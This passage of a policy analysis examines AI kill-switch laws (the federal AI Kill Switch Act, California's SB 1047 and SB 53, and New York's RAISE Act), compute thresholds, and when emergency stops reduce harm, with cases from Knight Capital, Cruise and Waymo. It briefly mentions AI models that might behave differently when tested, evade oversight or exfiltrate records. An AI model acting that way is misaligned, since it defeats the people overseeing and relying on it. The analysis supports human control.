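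| $3.92 (on demand, November 2026) | 26 million | 3.7×10²⁵ |

If the price of computing power halves, a developer can use twice as much without entering the tier, and the federal threshold rises from well below California's to above it. The threshold also depends on which price is used. October's advertised price gives a threshold more than a fifth lower than that month's transaction price. The Secretary would settle which price applies by determining the "prevailing market price".

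The bill's sponsors left a more serious gap by not specifying whether to use the price of computing at the time of training or today's price. The hourly rental price of an H100 rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to 7 September 2026, according to the South Korean news report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). Training a model with 5×10²⁵ operations would cost $93 million at the earlier price and $114 million at the later one. If today's price counts, that model would have entered the tier within a month without being changed. It could also leave the tier if prices fell.

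### SB 1047 and its veto

California's legislature had avoided this problem two years earlier. The text of SB 1047, as reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), bases training cost on the average market price at the start of training. The bill would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. On the assumptions used above, 10²⁶ operations cost more than $100 million whenever an H100 rents for over $1.44 an hour, so the cost test would have excluded models above the compute threshold only if prices fell below that.

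SB 1047 is the closest American precedent for the federal AI Kill Switch Act. Before training a covered model, a developer would have needed the ability to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant ending the training and stopping the model and all derivatives under the developer's control. The developer would also have had to write down the conditions for a shutdown and consider whether it could disrupt critical infrastructure. SB 1047's shutdown requirement would have applied before training began, whereas the federal bill applies only to companies with a product on the market and does not expressly cover training runs.

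Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous or more so. He thought this could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and so imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

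Newsom argued that the bill covered both too little and too much. These complaints are consistent if size is the wrong measure. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the bill addressed whether a model was safe to release in general and did not restrict functions. He said a developer that had met that standard was in compliance.

Mowshowitz was right about the shutdown duty. A shutdown switch in the developer's data centre does not limit a chatbot that answers billing questions, and customers lose nothing until somebody uses the switch. Newsom's veto message did not mention the shutdown duty, so the veto is not evidence that he opposed it. Newsom's point about small models is harder to answer, and later research has strengthened it.

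### What California and New York kept

Neither state has enacted a shutdown duty since. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must cover how they respond to critical safety incidents and how they manage the risk that a model used inside the company gets around its oversight. The law doesn't require a shutdown plan, but a developer that includes one in its framework must follow it.

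SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and drops the $100 million cost test. Its strictest duties apply to developers whose total revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The federal bill counts only revenue from the AI technology. A large retailer that trained its first big model would therefore count as a large developer under SB 53 immediately, but could stay outside the federal bill for years.

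New York's RAISE Act left out SB 1047's requirement that companies be able to halt their models, after its drafters studied the criticism of that bill, Government Technology reported. Unlike SB 1047, an earlier version of the RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, expressly covered models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a larger one. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 covered such models if their computing cost exceeded $5 million, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*.

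That clause was later removed. Hochul agreed with the legislature to align the act with California's law and signed the changes on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The changes take effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now uses California's definitions almost word for word and has neither a distillation clause nor a shutdown duty.

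| Measure | Computing test | Money test | Shutdown duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over $100 million of computing, priced at the start of training | Yes, before training |
| SB 53 (enacted 2025) | Over 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning | Over $500 million total revenue for the strictest duties | No |
| RAISE Act (as amended 2026) | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | No |
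| AI Kill Switch Act (introduced 2026) | No fixed number of operations | Over $100 million of computing, date of price unclear; at least $500 million revenue from the technology | Yes |

### Cheaper training, distillation and inference

A threshold in dollars or operations works only as long as dangerous models are expensive to train. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. Matching a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $11 million in two years at the low end of that range, or less than $2 million in one year at the high end. The range is too wide for a legislature to set a schedule of falling thresholds in law, which is a good reason for the federal bill's annual revisions.

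Lowering the line every year works only up to a point, because it brings in more and more developers. Barnett points out that if a single consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, governing AI through computing power would probably become infeasible. He is concerned with whether governments could halt AI development altogether, in which case one missed model could be a disaster. A law that requires brakes can miss some models and still be useful.

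The largest developers also benefit from better algorithms, so new abilities may still appear first in the most expensive models. A high threshold would then cover the first models to gain an ability but miss the cheaper ones that gain it later. How much this matters depends on how far behind the cheaper models are. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) predicts that the gap will shrink because each further increase in training brings a smaller gain. If so, a threshold would gradually stop separating the more dangerous models from the rest.

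Developers can also distil or reuse existing models to get comparable abilities with much less computing, and fine-tuning, which adjusts a trained model with further data, typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computing used in the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A company could spend $300 million training a model for internal use, then sell a distilled version that cost $10 million. Customers would get much of the original model's ability, but the product would be far below the federal threshold if only its own training counts.

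The federal bill may be worded broadly enough to prevent this. It applies to a system "developed utilizing" a quantity of computing power, and the company could hardly have developed the small model without the large one. But the same reading might cover a start-up that trained its model on the outputs of someone else's model, and the start-up may not know how much computing power that model took. The Secretary could settle the question with a rule that counts the larger model's computing power only when the same company or an affiliate trained it. SB 53 is clearer on fine-tuning, because its total includes any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that a developer applies to an earlier model.

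Even a perfect count of training would leave out the capability that a model can gain from more computing power at inference, which it can use to reason for longer or to make many attempts at a task. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that succeeds 1 per cent of the time would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and a 99 per cent chance in 500. Repeated attempts help only if a person or a program can recognise a successful one, which is easy for code that has to pass a test and hard for a business plan.

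Ansari suggests that an ability that requires 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers once might require only 10²⁴ in one that uses inference heavily. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but a hundredfold difference would put the model below every threshold discussed here. The AI Kill Switch Act selects companies by the cost of development, even though it would require them to be able to stop inference.

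*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends including inference in any measure of this kind, but it is less clear how a law would do so. The total computing power that all users consume mostly reflects a product's popularity. The amount available for a single task is a better guide to ability, but customers can change it after release. Barnett suggests that inference on a dangerous scale may need large clusters of chips, which are easier to monitor than small ones.

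Ansari concludes that training thresholds are useful as a first screen but inadequate on their own, which seems right for brakes too. A developer can estimate how much computing power a training run will use before it starts, and an inspector can check the estimate against records of chip use. Large size is a reason to examine a model more closely, but a threshold alone could miss small models that are unsafe.

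### Sorting by what a model can do

An alternative is to test models for dangerous abilities and require brakes on those that have them. The Future of Life Institute proposed such a system in 2023, with four levels adapted from a scale by Anthropic. Each level had a capability description, and the upper two also had computing triggers of 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ operations. The top level's requirements included a "non-removable kill-switch", and an international agency would have to certify a formal proof of safety before deployment.

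The top level is a very late point at which to require a kill switch, because it covers systems that could enable AI to do all economically valuable mental work as well as a human expert. The proposal doesn't expressly require one at the level below, even though a model there could substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show some ability to act autonomously. A model that can already do harm on its own needs a kill switch more urgently than this ordering implies.

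Under California's SB 53, each large developer defines its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and describes them in its published framework. Companies know their models best, but two companies can set different thresholds, and both have a commercial reason to set them high. A law requiring a stop mechanism would therefore need a common standard.

SB 53 also lists useful criteria for a good definition. When the state's Department of Technology recommends updates, it must consider whether developers can tell before training or deployment that a definition applies to them, whether this is simple to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. Computing power does well on all three criteria, while capability tests do badly because nobody can run them until the model exists, and outsiders need specialist staff and access to the model to repeat them. Testers may also have to start again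 whenever a developer fine-tunes the model or connects it to new tools.

A capability test can prove that a model has a dangerous ability, but it cannot easily rule one out, because the testers may not have tried hard enough. If a model fails a task in 300 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be about 1 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, a user who made several hundred attempts would probably succeed. Testers with a small budget can therefore pass a model that is dangerous in the hands of someone with a larger budget. A model might also behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested.

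SB 1047 combined thresholds with capability tests. Computing power and cost determined which developers had duties. Before release, each of these developers had to assess whether its model could cause or materially enable critical harm, and record the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. From 2026, it also had to hire an independent auditor every year. The shutdown duty did not depend on the test results, which was sensible because a negative result proves little.

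The Secretary of Homeland Security could write a similar rule under the AI Kill Switch Act, since capability is already among the factors to weigh. Every model above the computing threshold would need a brake, and a smaller model would need one if testing showed it had a listed ability, such as giving substantial help with making a biological weapon. Testing every small model would cost too much, so the agency would have to choose which to test, perhaps starting with those distilled from models already in the tier. It could still miss the cheap university model that Smith described to the Senate.

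## When stopping a system reduces harm and when it adds to it

Stopping an AI system helps only if the stopped state is safer than the running one and the stop comes before most of the damage. Even for a system in the top risk tier, which could do great harm, a stop may not meet both conditions.

### What counts as a safe state

Under Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a stop button or similar means that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". They must have this ability "as appropriate and proportionate", according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the text after the July 2026 amendments.

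The Act does not define a safe state. If the phrase covers only the AI system, software that balances a power grid complies once it stops sending instructions. If it also covers whatever the system controls, the grid has to be safe too. The wider reading makes more sense, because the aim of oversight under the same article is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and stopping the software would not protect people in a blackout.

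Stopping a system can also cause harm when the system controls no physical equipment. If an employer halts a program that sorts job applications, staff can read them the next day, but if a welfare office halts a program that approves payments, some people may be unable to pay their rent. The halt is safe only if the office has enough staff to approve payments by hand, or keeps paying people what they received the month before.

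EU law on machines is more explicit about when a stop is worthless. The Machinery Regulation requires machines to have an emergency stop, but it exempts hand-held and hand-guided machines. It also exempts any machine on which the device "would not lessen the risk", either because it would not shorten the stopping time or because it would not allow the special measures needed to deal with the danger. These rules are from the version that EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, published before the Digital Omnibus amended the regulation in July.

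Where the regulation requires an emergency stop, the device must halt the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks. If necessary, it must also trigger protective movements, such as rollers opening to release a trapped hand. The manufacturer may use it only as a backup to other safeguards.

The AI Act has no such exception. A company whose system cannot safely halt has to rely on the words "as appropriate and proportionate", or argue that people need only be able to intervene in the system, not interrupt it. A clearer rule would copy the machinery exception but require the provider to explain in writing why a stop would not reduce the risk, and to show what people can do instead when the system goes wrong.

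### Cutting the power or stopping under control

Cutting a machine's power is the quickest stop to carry out, and it works even if the control software has failed. But a heavy saw blade may keep spinning for some time without power, whereas a motor that still has power can brake it. A crane that lifts scrap metal with an electromagnet drops its load when the power is cut.

For ordinary use, the Machinery Regulation therefore requires a control that brings the machine safely to a complete stop, after which the energy supply to the moving parts is cut. It also allows a stop that leaves the energy on, as long as the control system monitors the machine and keeps it stationary. The machine must not drop anything it is holding, even in a power failure.

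Software can also be stopped either immediately or in a controlled way. Suppose an AI agent is moving a hospital's patient records to a new database when someone notices it behaving oddly. Killing the program immediately may leave the records split between the two databases, with some in neither. In a controlled stop, the agent finishes or reverses the current transfer, saves a log of what it has done and then loses its access.

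A controlled stop, however, depends on the software under suspicion. Letting the agent finish one transfer is probably safer if it is merely making mistakes, but if it is copying the records somewhere it shouldn't, every extra second adds to the damage. The hospital needs both kinds of stop. It can make the abrupt one less harmful by having the database undo any unfinished transfer, so that a clean halt doesn't depend on the agent.

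### Systems that must keep working

An aircraft cannot stop safely until it has landed. On many airliners, computers turn the pilot's movements of the controls into movements of the wing and tail surfaces, so a fault in one computer must not leave the pilot without control. Designers therefore fit several computers, and if one produces a different output from the rest, the system ignores that output and keeps running. Engineers call this design fail-operational, as distinct from a fail-safe design, which goes to a safe stop when it fails.

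Microsoft called its proposed brakes "fail-safe systems", but the electricity grids and water systems it wanted to protect are more like the aircraft, because people are harmed when the service stops.

Installing several computers helps less when they all run the same AI model. Three copies that receive the same data will tend to make the same mistake, so a vote among them will tend to miss it. The backup has to work differently. It might be a much simpler program that follows a fixed schedule for a few hours while engineers find the fault. Such a program will waste fuel and handle unexpected events poorly, but it only has to be safer than the faulty system and safer than having no control system.

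Stopping a protective system can also add to harm. If an AI system that controls a building's fire alarms starts raising false ones, switching it off ends the nuisance but leaves the building without working alarms. It is usually better to disconnect the system only after posting someone to watch for fires until a replacement is running.

### Two conditions for a useful stop

Even when a safe state exists, the system has to reach it in time:

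time to detect + time to decide + time to stop < time to serious harm

Suppose an AI system at a waterworks begins adding too much of a chemical, and the contaminated water will reach the first houses in 40 minutes. Sensors detect the problem after 15 minutes, the engineer on duty takes 10 minutes to decide, and the pumps take 5 minutes to shut down, so the stop is complete after 30 minutes, which is in time. If the engineer must first spend 20 minutes trying to reach the vendor, the stop takes 50 minutes with the same equipment and comes too late.

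An operator can improve the balance by making the stop automatic, which removes the delay while a person decides but causes more unnecessary stops. Limiting how fast the system can act also helps, because it gives people more time before serious harm occurs. At the waterworks, a valve that limits the dose would give the engineer more time than a better stop button would.

The other condition concerns cost, because an alarm may be false and a stop does some harm of its own. Stopping on an alarm pays when:

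*p* × harm of running on > harm of stopping

If *p*, the chance that the alarm is real, is 0.1 and a real failure would do $50 million of damage, letting the system run has an expected cost of $5 million, so a $2 million stop is worthwhile but a $10 million stop is not. The break-even value of *p* is the cost of stopping divided by the damage from a real failure, which is 4 per cent for the $2 million stop and 20 per cent for the $10 million stop.

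Of ten such alarms, about one will be real. If each stop costs $2 million, stopping every time costs $20 million, while ignoring all ten alarms costs about $50 million. An operator who stops every time will stop unnecessarily about nine times but still save about $30 million. At $10 million a stop, the same policy costs $100 million, about twice as much as ignoring the alarms. Reducing the cost of a stop can therefore matter as much as improving the alarm.

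The chance that an alarm is real, *p*, can realistically be as low as 0.1 even with a good detector, because serious failures are rare. For example, a detector might catch 99 per cent of failures and give a false alarm in 1 per cent of the hours when nothing is wrong. If the system fails in one hour out of a thousand, false alarms outnumber real ones by about ten to one, and *p* is about 0.09.

The calculation assumes that a stop prevents all the harm. If a late stop prevents only 30 per cent of it, the expected benefit in the example falls from $5 million to $1.5 million, and even the $2 million stop costs more than it is expected to save. An operator may then do better spending the money on warning people or repairing the damage.

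The formula also helps explain why a government might require a brake instead of leaving the matter to companies. Suppose a company would bear the whole $2 million cost of a stop but only $10 million of the $50 million in damage, with the public bearing the rest. The company's expected loss from running on is $1 million, so it keeps the system running even though stopping would be better for the company and the public combined. A regulator could make the opposite mistake and stop a system that should keep running, because it takes the blame for a disaster but doesn't pay for the stop.

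Nobody will know these numbers precisely in an emergency, and putting a price on deaths is contentious. Before an emergency, though, an operator can estimate the cost of a stop, which depends mostly on its own equipment and customers, and decide which alarms are serious enough to stop for. If a failure could do $50 billion of harm, a stop that costs $10 million is justified even if the chance of that failure is only 1 in 5,000, so having a stop that works matters much more than knowing *p* precisely.

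### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that handled roughly a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its software began buying and selling shares that nobody had ordered. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes what went wrong. Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying its findings.

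A technician had copied new code to seven of the eight servers that Knight used to send orders to the stock exchanges. The eighth still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused a setting that had once switched that function on. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter that tracked when an order was complete, and it had not retested the old function. The eighth server therefore kept sending orders for trades it had already made. It turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million, an average of about $10 million a minute.

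Knight could have detected the problem an hour and a half before the market opened. Starting at 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. But Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The limit was not linked to the software that sent the orders, and the main monitoring tool raised no automatic alarms. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion. If they grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million within the first second, so an automatic limit could have stopped the trading before staff could react.

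Instead, engineers looked for the fault while the software kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function there too. According to the SEC, the technology staff needed clear guidance "as to when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market".

The decision was easy under the cost condition. Disconnecting the servers would have lost Knight some business and annoyed its customers, but the cost seems unlikely to have approached $10 million a minute. Stopping would have reduced the risk without removing it, because Knight would still have held the shares it had already bought by mistake. The loss came from the time Knight spent trying to understand the fault before disconnecting the servers.

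An SEC rule adopted in November 2010 requires brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders above preset credit or capital limits, and requires the chief executive to certify the controls every year. In the first case under this rule, the SEC fined Knight $12 million.

EU law requires something closer to a literal kill switch. Under *Article 12 Kill functionality*, part of a 2017 regulation on algorithmic trading that the UK has kept, an investment firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all trading venues. It must also be able to identify the algorithm, trader or client behind each order, so that it can stop one without stopping everything. The European Securities and Markets Authority explained in *Kill functionality* (2017) that a firm need not have a single button for every system, but a single decision by the firm must be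 enough to withdraw all the orders or any part of them. The authority also mentions gradual procedures to limit market disorder, since a large firm's sudden withdrawal can itself disturb prices.

Trading firms need both a way to cancel unexecuted orders and preset limits that block new ones. Cancelling orders doesn't reverse trades that have gone through, and Knight's server would have replaced the cancelled orders within a second. Preset limits don't withdraw orders already waiting at an exchange. This combination is also a reasonable model for AI agents, with one control to prevent new actions and another to recall those still in progress.

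### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, assembled a timeline from the reports of investigators hired by Cruise. The taxi hit the pedestrian at 18.6 miles an hour, ran over her and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. It began to move again at 1.83 seconds and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles an hour, before coming to rest at 8.8 seconds.

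The taxi moved as part of an automated response meant to make the situation safer. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that after a collision the software either kept the car where it was or pulled it over, depending on the type of crash. It wrongly classified this one as a side collision and started to pull over.

After a failure, an automated car tries to reach a stopped state that engineers call a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that, despite the name, the standard definition doesn't guarantee minimal risk. A car at the kerb is normally safer than one in a traffic lane, but this one was safe only if it stayed exactly where it was, because someone was under it and the software had failed to recognise that.

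No human could have corrected the mistake in time. A twentieth of a second after the taxi stopped, its software had decided to move. Remote staff connected within about five seconds. The taxi might have continued for up to 100 feet if it hadn't detected its wheels slipping. A stop button in the remote centre would have passed an inspection, but staff couldn't have used it soon enough to help the pedestrian.

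Koopman recommends a brief wait for remote assistance after any detected collision, and the cost condition strongly supports this. If blocking a lane for half a minute costs other drivers $50 worth of time and dragging a person does $5 million worth of harm, waiting is worthwhile whenever the chance that someone is trapped exceeds 1 in 100,000. Machinery law similarly requires an emergency stop to stay engaged until someone deliberately releases it, and releasing it must only permit a restart, not trigger one. Cruise's own remedy was an update that would have kept the taxi stationary in this crash.

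Koopman suggests that Cruise's decision to design its cars to move so quickly may have been influenced by criticism of earlier incidents in which stranded robotaxis blocked traffic, though he has no direct evidence from Cruise. If he is right, pressure to reduce the harm of stopping led Cruise to design cars that didn't stop when they should have.

The company also kept the rest of its cars on the road for three weeks after the collision, a decision Koopman criticises. California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, and two days later the company paused driverless operation everywhere. That same day, it finished estimating that a collision of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. For a fleet that drives a million miles a month, that is roughly a 1 to 10 per cent chance each month.

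The estimate took 24 days to produce, so it could not have guided the decision on the first night. At that point, a company knows there has been a serious accident, but it doesn't know what caused the fault or the value of *p*. A short suspension while engineers look for the cause is sensible, because a few days without taxis does far less harm than a second accident would. A pause of that length would be harder to justify for a system that runs a city's water supply.

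### Waymo in the San Francisco blackout

Waymo's cars had the opposite problem two years later. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. In doubtful cases, a car would send a remote worker a request to confirm that it could go, and wait for the answer.

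That is a good rule for one car, because the wait usually lasts a few seconds and the check may prevent a crash. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But at about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation began to far exceed their normal volume. Answers took longer, and some cars stood waiting at junctions that were already congested. In a filing with California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported 1,593 stops of at least two minutes between noon and 11 p.m., among 829 vehicles that spent some time in the affected area. Over 96 per cent ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo's count also includes cars held up by ordinary traffic rather than dark signals.

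The consequences were worse than one would expect from the averages. After a city hearing in March 2026, San Francisco's county transportation authority (SFCTA) reported that people had to retrieve vehicles manually at least 63 times. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. (The authority also says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure appears to be the number of stops, not cars.) In at least one case, emergency workers trying to reach Waymo waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

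A small overload can cause long waits. Suppose ten remote workers can each answer one request a minute and the cars send twelve. The queue grows by two a minute, so after an hour 120 cars are waiting, and the last will wait 12 minutes for an answer. Waymo declined to tell the hearing how many cars it had for each remote worker, so nobody outside the company can work out how close its remote workers were to their limit on a normal day.

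Stopped cars also obstruct one another. A legal scholar writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, and that clearing the jam could mean moving particular cars first. This is difficult if the software and the remote staff treat each car separately. Stopping 100 cars may therefore do far more than 100 times the harm of stopping one, and tests of a single car will not reveal this. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raised the possibility of an earthquake, flood or fire in which hundreds of stopped cars keep emergency crews from people who need them.

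Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m., nearly an hour after the surge began. It told the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. This controlled stop was much safer than leaving cars wherever they were waiting, but it came late, because Waymo had detected some dark signals as early as noon.

Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, which should help it detect problems sooner. It has also given the cars information about power cuts so that they need fewer confirmations and can cross junctions "more decisively". That will reduce the queues, but the cars will rely more on their own judgement in conditions where Waymo used to want confirmation. After Cruise, it would be worth publishing how often the cars get such crossings wrong. Keeping new trips out of a blacked-out district would also reduce the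 queues, without making the cars take more risk.

A widely used AI model presents the same difficulty. Its developer may be able to suspend one customer's access with little disruption, but a shutdown simultaneously stops every product that relies on the model, as happened in June 2026 when a US order took two Anthropic models offline. If those customers all have the same backup supplier, their combined demand may overwhelm it.

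### Falling back on people or older software

When a service must continue, how much a stop helps depends on what takes over. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consider requiring the ability to move dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version of the technology. The Secretary would also have to consider the risk that a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, but would not be required to act on either consideration.

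The bill also places its duties on the companies that sell access to large models. A developer can keep last year's model available, but it can't ensure that a water company has someone on the night shift who knows how to run the pumps. The EU's Article 14 is more useful here because it allows a provider to identify safety measures for the deployer to carry out. A law that aims to protect infrastructure should require the deployer to have a fallback and show that it works.

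Returning to an earlier version is attractive because people have used it before, and it may be the quickest remedy for a bad update. It can also make matters worse, as it did when Knight removed its new code. The old function had once worked, but the software around it had changed. The SEC concluded that retesting the function in 2005 could have revealed the missing counter. An operator that relies on an older model should run it regularly with current data and equipment. The operator should also check whether the older model has the same fault as the newer one, since they may well share it if both learned from the same data.

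Manual control has a different weakness, which is that staff may no longer be able to do the job. When an AI system handles the routine work, staff lose the practice that kept them competent. They then have to take over when conditions are at their worst, with little warning and perhaps no clear idea of what the system was just doing. New employees may never have run the plant by hand. Staff may also come to trust the system too much to notice that it needs stopping. Article 14 addresses this by requiring that overseers be able to remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output.

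Loss of skill affects both conditions for a useful stop. People who are out of practice take longer to decide and run the plant less well after taking over. Suppose an hour of manual operation costs $2 million in disruption when the staff are well trained, but $10 million five years later, when the experienced operators have retired. On the earlier figures, an alarm with a 10 per cent chance of being real used to justify a stop and now doesn't, even though the AI system and its stop button have not changed.

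Written instructions don't solve this. Koopman reports from the investigation that Cruise had a playbook for responding to a crash, but its staff set it aside on the night because it was "too manually intensive". He recommends regular practice and notes that the investigators' reports don't mention any.

For a power or water company, practice would mean handing control to the staff on ordinary days, first in a simulator and then in the real plant when demand is low. Four hours of practice a month would take up about half of one per cent of the plant's running time. The company should record how long the handover takes and compare it with the time in which a fault could do serious harm. If the night shift needs 50 minutes and water affected by a fault reaches the first houses in 40, the company has to train the shift, add people to it or restrict what the AI system may do at night.

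## How strong the brake must be at each risk tier

A law can require a brake for top-tier systems without specifying what the brake must be able to do or how often it may fail. These are separate requirements. For example, a speed limiter does little but rarely fails, while a shutdown command that nobody has ever used is drastic but may not work. The AI Kill Switch Act covers what the brake must be able to do in some detail but sets no figure for how often it may fail.

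### The ladder in the AI Kill Switch Act

The bill, which Broadband Breakfast reported was still in the House Homeland Security Committee at the end of November, would require covered companies to maintain four abilities. They must be able to stop inference, end users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the technology down. The Secretary of Homeland Security would also have to consider requiring a graduated set of measures:

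- throttling the model's inference, its users' access or its computing power
- disabling or restricting one capability
- suspending the technology
- shutting it down
- moving the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version

The sponsors' summary, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), lists throttling among the capabilities developers would need. Under the bill's text, the Secretary would decide whether to require it.

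The measures would match the severity and immediacy of a particular risk, not the system's tier. Since the bill has only one tier, every covered model would need the same abilities. That suits general-purpose models, whose developers can't know which emergency to expect, but a power company can't tell from the bill which measures its own software needs.

Throttling makes customers wait longer. Cutting an agent from 60 actions a minute to 6 gives its supervisors ten times as long to notice a mistake. This helps if harm builds up gradually, as Knight Capital's losses did, but not if a single command can open the wrong valve. Throttling is a sensible requirement for agents and general-purpose models, but a poor one for software that balances a power grid, where late corrections can be as dangerous as none.

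Disabling a capability affects only the customers who use it. A vendor can cut off an agent's access to email or plant controls by disconnecting the tool. Disabling an ability built into the model, such as writing malicious code, is harder because there is no separate part to disconnect. The vendor has to filter requests and answers, and some harmful ones will get through.

Suspending a system stops its useful work along with the harmful work, but a false alarm may interrupt service for only a few hours. Suspension is probably all the law needs to require for a program that sorts job applications. The bill does not define how a shutdown differs from a suspension. If a shutdown means taking the system apart and checking it before any restart, customers could be without it for weeks, so requiring one makes sense mainly for systems that could do severe harm.

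The bill lists moving to a backup last, although it is no harsher than a shutdown. It causes the least disruption in an emergency but is the most expensive measure to prepare, because someone has to keep the backup ready and staffed. Only systems that must keep working justify that expense, and for them the other measures are of little use without a backup.

### Trading halts as a graduated brake

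US stock exchanges already operate a graduated brake. If the S&P 500 share index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, they all stop trading for 15 minutes. A fall of 13 per cent triggers another 15-minute pause, and a fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day. The 15-minute pauses don't apply in the last 35 minutes of the trading day.

The industry adopted the first market-wide circuit breaker in 1988, after the Dow Jones index fell 508 points, or 22.6 per cent, in a day. According to IEX's *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers (Part 1)* (2020), the brake first operated in October 1997, when the index fell 554 points, which was by then only 7.2 per cent. Because the limits were fixed numbers of points, a decade of rising share prices had made the brake far more sensitive than its designers intended. The exchanges later switched to percentages. An AI law that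 fixes its triggers in dollars or numbers of users would need similar revision.

The brake did not operate again until March 2020, when the pandemic triggered it on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th, each time at the 7 per cent level. A halt could backfire if traders who expect it rush to sell first, which economists call the magnet effect. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy pointed out that traders might instead hold back their orders to avoid triggering a halt that would leave them unable to trade.

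Researchers at the World Federation of Exchanges (WFE) found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the four halts, which is evidence against the magnet effect. Selling pressure eased after trading resumed. The federation represents the exchanges that run such halts, but a separate analysis, *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, was also favourable to the halts on balance. It found that prices became more volatile immediately after reopening and the gap between buying and selling prices widened, but trading volume also rose and buyers returned to the shares that had fallen furthest.

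Four halts in ten days, all during one crisis, are thin evidence, and earlier studies of trading halts gave mixed results. China's experience was much worse. The authorities suspended its system of market-wide halts in January 2016 after four days, and BloombergQuint's *Do ‘Circuit Breakers’ Calm Markets or Panic Them?* reports that the halts were blamed for feeding panic selling. China's limits, 5 and 7 per cent, were so close together that traders returning from the first pause had good reason to fear that the market would soon close for the day.

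The American design suggests that the first step for AI should be automatic, brief and cause little disruption, with a much higher threshold for the next step. Setting those thresholds is difficult because no single public number, like a share index, measures how dangerously an AI system is behaving. Developers would have to use substitutes such as an agent's spending per hour or the number of its actions that a filter blocks. Customers who know the limit may also work around it, for example by opening a second account when the first slows down after 1,000 requests.

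### Safety integrity levels

For the question of how often a brake may fail, engineers have an established answer in IEC 61508, an international standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety equipment. It uses four safety integrity levels. For a protective function that is rarely needed, each level is a range for the probability of failure on demand, meaning the chance that the function fails when it is needed. Torres-Echeverria (2014), in *On the Use of LOPA and Risk Graphs for SIL determination*, gives the ranges:

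| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10 to 100 times |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

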